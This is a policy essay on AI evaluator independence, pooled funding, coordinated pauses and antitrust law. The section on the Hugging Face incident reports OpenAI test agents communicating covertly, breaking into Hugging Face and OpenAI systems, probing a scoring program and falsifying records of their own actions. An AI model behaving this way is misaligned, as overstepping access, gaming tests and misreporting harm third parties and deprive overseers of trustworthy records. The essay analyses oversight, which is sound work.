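The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one achieved. Two of the changes would also be harder to copy in AI. The first, random assignment, works when auditors are interchangeable. People who measure chimney smoke largely are, but a specialist in biological weapons cannot replace a specialist in computer security. The second is having another team repeat the tests. That team can repeat a hacking test fairly easily, but it may reasonably disagree with the first about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

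### What an unpaid team learned about the Hugging Face attack

A developer still has influence over evaluators it doesn't pay. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two staff from the non-profit evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that METR took no payment, although the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

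OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the team established that about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the program scoring their test worked than to steal the answers. Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. The team found successful falsifications, all small, in roughly 7 per cent of the records it examined.

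The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough data. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that this left a gap, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. They then drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

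OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, but the work took six days over three visits. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra says the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" during that time. The team learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. Even with the extra days, the transcripts were so long that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes.

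The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added about whether the test itself contributed to the misbehavior. The team therefore did not assess:

- how training had produced the behavior
- whether similar incidents had happened before
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and repairs worked
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the period under review

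Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, thought the break-in at OpenAI was probably more important than the part his colleague had investigated. The question about earlier incidents also mattered. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The METR report could neither support nor refute this allegation.

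The investigators also could not run the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. The day before agreeing to the seven questions, METR had published its view of what a full investigation would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, this included running the models involved and analysing their training data.

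OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version contained more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the omissions noted in the report.

The investigators worried that a report too uncomfortable for OpenAI would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. METR acknowledges in a footnote that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. In Gujarat, by contrast, a factory under the new system had to accept the auditor assigned to it, so the auditor did not need to worry about being invited back.

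### Promises of independence, and talks about control

In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same at his company. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said its evaluators should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters. Altman also promised them "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

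Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency" of the work, but believes the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

One evaluation contract probably matters less to a firm as large as Accenture than to a small non-profit. But Accenture also helps Anthropic get more businesses to use its AI tools. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found no mention of this possible conflict in either company's announcement. The situation resembles that of Arthur Andersen, whose consulting work gave it a reason to keep its audit client happy.

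Companies and evaluators then had to put the promises into contracts. Two unnamed people told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies feared losing trade secrets. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports but would remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

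These replies leave the companies with considerable power. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, its first embedded evaluator would need the company's approval to publish. OpenAI's position is less restrictive, but much of the evidence about a model's risks is confidential, so an evaluator might be allowed to write "we found the safeguards inadequate" but not to publish the test that showed it.

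One idea in the talks was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This was meant to prevent leaks, but it would make companies harder to compare. Earlier in 2026, METR had examined internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). One evaluator could therefore compare four rivals without a shared body, although each had to agree to take part.

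Evaluators also need employees to talk to them. That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

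Both explanations could be true, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing the messages and the rules. Either way, other employees may become more cautious, and an evaluator would then hear less about problems missing from the company's records.

### The contracts that followed

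By mid-October, a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. It also names SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, as an evaluator.

METR then published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. But according to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of what might slow the research down. Readers can see the conclusion and know that evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

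This report is weak evidence that Anthropic lets evaluators publish bad news, because rapid progress may alarm officials but please investors. An earlier case is stronger evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review finding that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic still let METR review two sections of its next risk report that autumn.

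On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

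Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the main terms of its contract in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, examining how well the company tests its models for deception and similar faults. OpenAI pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce a fee. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information.

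The contract bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce will examine at least one. Without published results, rivals can learn less about these models than about released ones. Transluce may state publicly which access requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but rivals will not.

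Apollo Research is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

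OpenAI must also approve in advance which employees can talk freely to Apollo's team. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed able to interview employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

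Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, so OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. The accord requires only some independent auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI could comply with it without keeping Altman's promise. However, OpenAI calls the current arrangement a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

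Findings from the Apollo and Transluce pilots will not be available for some time. Transluce's six-week pilot ends in January 2027, and Apollo's four-month pilot ends around March.

### Small evaluators and very large developers

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, while the leading developers employ thousands. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Anthropic's reported cash of $131 billion is more than 1,800 times that $71 million.

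More money would let METR hire people and turn down fees, but it would not give METR more time with a model. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this.

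METR also acknowledges that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Donors can replace developers' fees but can't provide this access, so an evaluator funded entirely by charity could still lose most of its work if one or two companies stopped inviting it.

### Which remedies would work

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they put this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, or $50 million to $250 million from five developers. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

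If developers pay evaluators through a pooled fund, no single developer can punish a strict evaluator by withholding its fee. But developers might jointly prefer lenient evaluators, so the fund would be safer if their contributions were fixed for several years and they could not dismiss its board.

Random assignment works only if several evaluators can do the same job. A fund could keep a list of evaluators for each specialty and draw a name from the relevant list before each major release. If only one group is qualified to test for a certain biological danger, the fund can't assign that work at random. It could instead pay a second team to repeat some of the group's tests, and could also help other groups gain the same skills.

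A fixed term makes it harder for a developer to dismiss an evaluator after a bad report. If the developer can renew the term, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient near the end of it, so a single long term is better than several short ones. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in Britain must. But the METR team's understanding changed greatly in six days, so frequent rotation would waste much of what evaluators learn. A single three-year term might be a reasonable compromise.

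An evaluator who hopes to work for OpenAI may not want to embarrass it, and AI companies can pay far more than a non-profit. A two-year ban on evaluators joining AI companies would reduce the temptation to go easy on them, but it might also deter good researchers from becoming evaluators, in a field that has few of them. Evaluators who still own shares in an AI company they used to work for would need to sell those shares or stay out of evaluations of that company.

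Under publication by default, the evaluator could publish on an agreed date unless the developer had identified specific passages to remove. The evaluator would mark the gaps and explain how they affected the conclusions. METR already does part of this in its reports, and the Transluce and Apollo contracts allow it. Readers still have to take the evaluator's word that a missing passage does not matter, and the evaluator may want to be invited back. A neutral referee who could read the full report and reject unjustified redactions would strengthen that assurance.

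| Remedy | What one developer can do alone | What a shared body could add |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Give several years' money to an independent trust | A fund that pays evaluators at every member |
| Random assignment | Let a neutral party draw from a list of evaluators | One draw for all members, with enough work to support several evaluators |
| Repeat checks | Pay a second team, though it would be choosing that team too | A checking team that no member has chosen |
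| Fixed terms | Sign a long contract that it cannot cancel | Protection for an evaluator that other members would like to avoid |
| Limits on later employment | Promise not to hire its evaluators for two years | A rule against moving to any member, which also protects secrets |
| Publication by default | Put it in the contract and allow evaluators to disclose redactions | A referee for disputes, and the same rules for every report |

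A developer could therefore adopt most of these remedies now, at least in part, without waiting for its rivals, but it could also drop them when its contracts end.

A government could do much of what the table assigns to a shared body. Fathom, a policy non-profit, wants governments to license independent verifiers. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to rely on large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". In September, California's governor signed two bills involving such verifiers. But licensing verifiers would not by itself stop developers from choosing the most lenient one.

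Evaluators could also strengthen their bargaining position by acting together. If one group refuses a contract that lets the developer suppress findings, the developer can hire another, but if every respected group refuses, the developer has to offer better terms or go without a credible evaluation. Evaluators have begun to act together through AEF-1 and a public letter in September. The letter's signatories, more than 200 researchers according to Reuters, ask for broad access, protection from retaliation and independent control of findings. Transluce cites AEF-1 but still accepted OpenAI's limits, so these minimum conditions do not yet stop an evaluator from agreeing to less.

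## Who must take part, and may rivals lawfully agree to slow down?

A joint pause binds only the companies that agree to it. While they wait, a developer outside the agreement can keep training and selling models.

### What an outsider does to a member's promise

Suppose the members of a shared body agree to hold back a certain kind of model for six months. Each month costs a member 10 while no outsider sells a better model, and 40 once one does. If the nearest outsider is nine months behind, the pause costs the member 60. If the outsider is two months behind, it costs 2 × 10 + 4 × 40 = 180. Under the same rules, a member that would lose 120 by leaving the body keeps its promise in the first case and leaves in the second.

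The outsider also makes the pause less effective. If the outsider releases an equally dangerous model two months into the pause, the members' remaining four months of restraint protect the public much less.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost with commentary, Amodei wrote in November that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic had just delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. If members had a nine-month lead and outsiders kept up their pace, three pauses of three months each would use up that lead.

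In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett thought that fears of China catching up during a pause were exaggerated. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, and fear of their own government to make those companies wary of building frontier models. The last reason is less convincing if China is now at most a year behind.

### More competitors, and more knowledge about them

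The number of competitors matters even before anyone makes a promise. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. As in Emery-Xu and colleagues' later model, chance sets each team's capability, each team chooses a safety level $s$ between zero and one that slows it down, and the winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Here the best performer always wins, and capability is equally likely to take any value from zero to a known maximum $\mu$. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, $1-e$ if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, so $e$ measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. When $\mu$ is high, skill counts for more than cutting corners.

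Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, and each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises that chance by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

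$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or 1 if that is lower. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own AI unsafe.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $e$ at 0.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, $\mu=2$ | Five teams, $\mu=2$ | Two teams, $\mu=4$ | Five teams, $\mu=4$ |
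|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 19% | 44% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

Extra competitors usually make disaster more likely, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

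The risk is always lowest when nobody knows anything, but developers do know roughly what their own models can do. It is less clear whether they should also know about their rivals. Knowing about rivals raises the risk in every column above, but Armstrong and colleagues find that it can lower the risk when skill matters little and the teams don't much mind losing. It is also less dangerous in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, where a small lead doesn't always win.

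The model assumes a single race, equal hostility between all the teams, and no agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the number of teams by merging them. A shared body that held four of five developers to one safety level might have a similar effect, making the race closer to one between two teams. But the model doesn't include such a body, and the fifth developer would still have its own reasons to choose a lower safety level.

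### Promises that depend on others joining

Alaga and Schuett doubt that a developer would let an auditor stop its work unless its main competitors took part too. A developer can deal with this by promising to pause only once enough rivals have made the same promise.

Suppose there are five developers. Each one that pauses makes everybody safer, which is worth 15 to every developer. A developer that pauses alone loses 100 in business, and this loss falls by 20 for each rival that also pauses.

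| Developers that pause | Result for each one that pauses | Result for each one that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 − 100 = −85 | +15 |
| 3 | 45 − 60 = −15 | +45 |
| 4 | 60 − 40 = +20 | +60 |
| 5 | 75 − 20 = +55 | – |

No developer would pause alone. If the agreement starts once four of the five developers have signed, the four signers can gain from it, but each would rather be the fifth, which gets 60 without giving up anything. If the agreement starts only when all five have signed, no developer gains by staying out, because one that refuses gets nothing instead of 55. However, any one developer can block the agreement by refusing to sign.

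Treaties between states have been blocked by holdouts or have taken effect without a major party. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force three decades later because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by at least 55 states, including developed countries that produced at least 55 per cent of the developed countries' total carbon dioxide emissions. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, then the largest emitter. AI developers could also set a threshold by share of computing power instead of naming companies, but they would have to decide how large an outsider they could tolerate.

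A conditional promise to pause needs as much checking as any other. In the example, if two of the five developers sign but secretly keep working, the other three each lose 15. A developer that suspects this may resume work, and one that just wants to resume can claim to suspect it. An inspector therefore has to confirm that the other developers have joined on the same terms and are keeping to them.

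Alaga and Schuett also warn that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, or that a lagging one might do so to catch up. They suggest making evaluations open to scrutiny and protecting whistleblowers, since several teams inside the company would probably have to know about the deception.

### Where the missing developers stand

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the standards authority. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He argues that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product (Clubic, *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*). That incentive works for dangers that customers can see and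 that affect them, but it is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during a test.

xAI's position is harder to read. Elon Musk responded to Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right", but xAI is not among the three companies planning the authority. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, has a clearer position. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, and fears that regulation would slow innovation.

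Open-weight developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and change the models. A company cannot withdraw such a model once others have copied it, so Alaga and Schuett want participants in a pausing scheme not to publish the weights of frontier models. An open-weight developer would have to give up part of its business to join. These companies do not all take the same position, though. France's Mistral AI, which publishes the weights of many of its models, signed both the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the Paris call of November 2026.

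China's Zhipu signed in Seoul too, but public Chinese reactions to the 2026 plans have come mainly from the state press. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily calling Amodei's proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". China Daily is a state newspaper, so its editorial is weak evidence of what Chinese companies would accept. Still, those companies have little reason to trust the plan, because Amodei had written that he wanted to widen the American lead. His plan would include undemocratic governments, with inspections, only in its third step.

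### Safety as a defence in American law

Competition law may prevent rival developers from agreeing to slow down, even if they all want to. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal *per se*, without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. People who lose money from an illegal agreement can sue for three times their loss.

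*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. The firm thinks a safety justification would be unlikely to save an agreement whose only purpose was to restrict production.

The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred members from discussing prices with clients who had not yet chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. Congress had decided in favor of competition, and defendants cannot argue under the rule of reason that competition itself is harmful.

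A lawyer defending an agreement between AI developers would do better to argue that a particular rule helps the market to work than to make the usual argument for a joint pause, which is that competition pushes developers to release unsafe models. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televising college football because teams have to agree on some rules to have a sport at all, though it still struck down the limits.

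David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, makes a similar argument for AI. Clubic reports his view that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as ancillary restraints, which are limits that support a legitimate joint activity. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the developers have trapped themselves by talking about slowing down, since competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. In his view, they should have stressed common safety procedures and presented slower releases only as a result.

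### From shared tests to an agreed pause

Developers could make four kinds of agreement about dangerous models, and the legal risk is greater for agreements that leave each developer less freedom to decide for itself.

| Agreement | What each developer still decides | Legal risk in the United States | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Whether to use them, and what to release | Low | A test that favors some members' products |
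| Shared incident reports | How to respond | Low to moderate | Release dates, prices or product plans in the reports |
| Common release standard | When to release a model that passes | Moderate to high | A standard with no clear link to a danger, or one that outsiders can't meet |
| Agreed pause | Very little until the pause ends | High | No specific danger, no end date, or higher profits for members |

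Shared test methods resemble ordinary technical standards. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge registered research ventures and standards bodies under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual losses. But Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for an agreement to pace development.

Incident reports also have some official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share information about cybersecurity threats. A report that "our agents escaped through a flaw in the network filter" helps other developers fix the same flaw. If the developer adds "so our next model won't be ready until March", the others also learn that they can wait until March to release theirs.

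A common release standard keeps some products off the market, so how its members write it matters more. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), a private fire-safety association was deciding whether to allow plastic tubing for wires in its electrical code, which many local governments adopted as law. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, before the tripling that antitrust law requires, and the Supreme Court held that Allied Tube, one of the steel makers, could not escape liability by treating the vote as a form of lobbying. The Court accepted that safety standards can help competition when they rest on expert judgement and the procedure keeps members' commercial interests from biasing them.

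An agreed pause carries the most legal risk. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could reduce it by each promising to pause without discussing it with the others, or by letting an auditor pass on the warnings. Neither method is certain to work. A public promise to pause "if our rivals do" may look like an invitation to make a deal, so the conditional promises that would help most are also legally risky. Courts can also treat rivals' separate contracts with the same middleman, such as an auditor, as one agreement between the rivals if each signed on the understanding that the others would.

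Enforcing the pause would also be difficult. Alaga and Schuett mention that cloud providers might cut off computing power to developers that break a commitment to pause, but warn against retaliating against companies that never joined. Some cloud providers also have a stake in the outcome because they part-own AI developers. According to AI Central's critical newsletter piece *The "Safety" Cartel*, Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic.

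### How far government involvement protects a body

American developers may lobby Congress together, because competition law generally doesn't prohibit joint lobbying. If Congress then requires a pause, the developers don't need an agreement with each other. A statute would also bind developers that refuse to join a voluntary body. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

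Informal approval from officials protects companies much less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that government employees had known of their scheme to raise gasoline prices. The Supreme Court said this gave them no immunity, since Congress had not authorised the scheme. AI developers therefore shouldn't assume that a White House invitation to set standards together makes it lawful for them to agree on a pause.

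A self-regulatory organisation created under a statute has more protection from competition law, but only for what the statute requires. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas broker who was not a member, without giving him notice, reasons or a hearing. The exchange had a legal duty to regulate its members, but the Supreme Court held that this duty displaced competition law only as far as necessary to make the securities statute work, and that punishing the broker without a hearing was not necessary. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court gave the exchange immunity for its fixed commission rates because the SEC actively supervised them.

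A body modelled on FINRA could gain similar protection if Congress created it and a public agency supervised its decisions. The planned authority would start without either, so if it expelled a developer or told customers not to buy an outsider's model, it would have to defend itself under ordinary competition law.

### What companies and officials said in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on whether they needed an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one and said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Sam Altman wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption". These positions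 may be compatible, since talking about safety is legally much easier than agreeing to delay products.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

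The Justice Department was less definite. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, was open to "creative solutions" but determined to stop unlawful collaboration. He declined to comment on reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models.

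Companies also lack general guidance on collaborating with competitors, because the agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in 2026. The comment period closed in May, and they had still not issued one when AI Central wrote after that.

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The Korea Times's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies made the subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to slow down. As evidence, the plaintiffs cite the executives' public replies to Amodei on 12 September and a July statement by employees about the pressure not to slow down alone. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

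The published evidence of an agreement looks thin. Courts generally require more than similar public statements to infer one, and the July statement asked for government support, which is closer to lobbying. But a company now has to consider that a plaintiff may quote any enthusiastic reply it makes to a rival's proposal.

Some lawyers think an antitrust exemption is unnecessary. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

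### The position in European law

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition. It allows an exception if the agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in place. A pause by every frontier developer might not meet the last condition even if it improved safety.

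Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a technical standard will normally be lawful if anyone affected can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and everyone can use it on fair terms. A voluntary test method could meet these conditions, but a binding release standard could not, because members would have to follow it. A binding standard could still be lawful, though its members would have to defend it on the basis of its particular effects.

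Hua and Belfield, in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), examine proposals for cooperation between AI companies, mainly under European law. One is OpenAI's promise in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. They find tensions with the law but think careful design can reconcile many forms of cooperation with it, for example by limiting the commercial information that companies exchange.

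European law also punishes companies for agreeing to do too little. Several German carmakers lawfully worked together on technology to clean diesel exhaust, but then agreed not to clean it better than the law required. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for this in 2021. According to Clubic, former Justice Department official Roger Alford thinks AI developers could face similar charges if they agreed not to adopt safety measures. A common release standard should therefore be a minimum that any member may exceed. This would also limit the damage if members voted for a lenient test.

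### Does a shared standard keep out competitors?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's legislative plan regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. He argues that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", according to Ya Libnan. A $5 million audit would cost Anthropic about 0.1 per cent of its 2025 revenue, but would cost a company with $20 million in revenue a quarter of it.

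A shared standard could also exclude competitors even without a high price. The newsletter AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can pass it. It later made a related criticism of the White House accord, which asks for internal teams and committees that the large developers already have. AI Central argues that if Congress copied the accord into law, the signatories would already comply, while open-weight and mid-sized developers would have to build those teams and committees from nothing.

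Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, says "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules under a waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest too.

Members of other industries have used safety codes and oversight boards against their competitors. The steel companies used a safety code to keep plastic tubing out. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board run mostly by practising dentists had sent dozens of letters ordering non-dentists, who often charged less, to stop whitening teeth, although consumers had made few complaints of harm.

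The evidence that AI developers want to exclude competitors is mostly indirect. It shows that they could benefit from doing so, not that they designed the rules for that purpose. Anthropic is losing time against rivals of its own size by delaying the training of its next model. The loudest opponents of a shared standard also include Meta and Nvidia, which could easily afford an audit. But a company can sincerely want a safety rule and also notice that smaller competitors will find it harder to follow.

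### Rules that would limit exclusion

A body could charge fees in proportion to revenue and pay for the audits itself. At 0.1 per cent, Anthropic would pay about $4.6 million and the company with revenue of $20 million would pay $20,000. An audit would still take staff time and delay a release. The body would depend on its largest members for money, so it should not give them more votes for paying more.

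A capability threshold, as in Hassabis's plan, would exempt most small companies from the full tests. This answers much of Sacks's objection about small custom models, but not all of it, because safety advocates worry that people can download and alter some smaller models until few safeguards are left. A cheap first test could identify the few that need a closer look. Independent experts would have to set the threshold, because a large developer could otherwise place it just below a competitor's next model.

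The steel companies won their vote because anyone could join the association, so open membership is not enough protection. A body of AI developers would therefore need to limit how many votes any one interest can hold, and to include people who neither build nor sell models. *Silver* suggests that the body owes notice, reasons and a hearing to a company it rejects or punishes. The company should also be able to have its model tested without becoming a member.

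Public supervision would help with both exclusion and legality. In the dentists' case, the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people in the trade has no antitrust immunity unless the state actively supervises it. For an AI body, active supervision would require officials to read its rules, have the power to reject them, and hear appeals from outsiders. Congress would have to give an agency this job, and the agency would need staff who understand the tests. It would also have to be willing to approve a justified strict rule, even if the rule kept a smaller company's model off the market.
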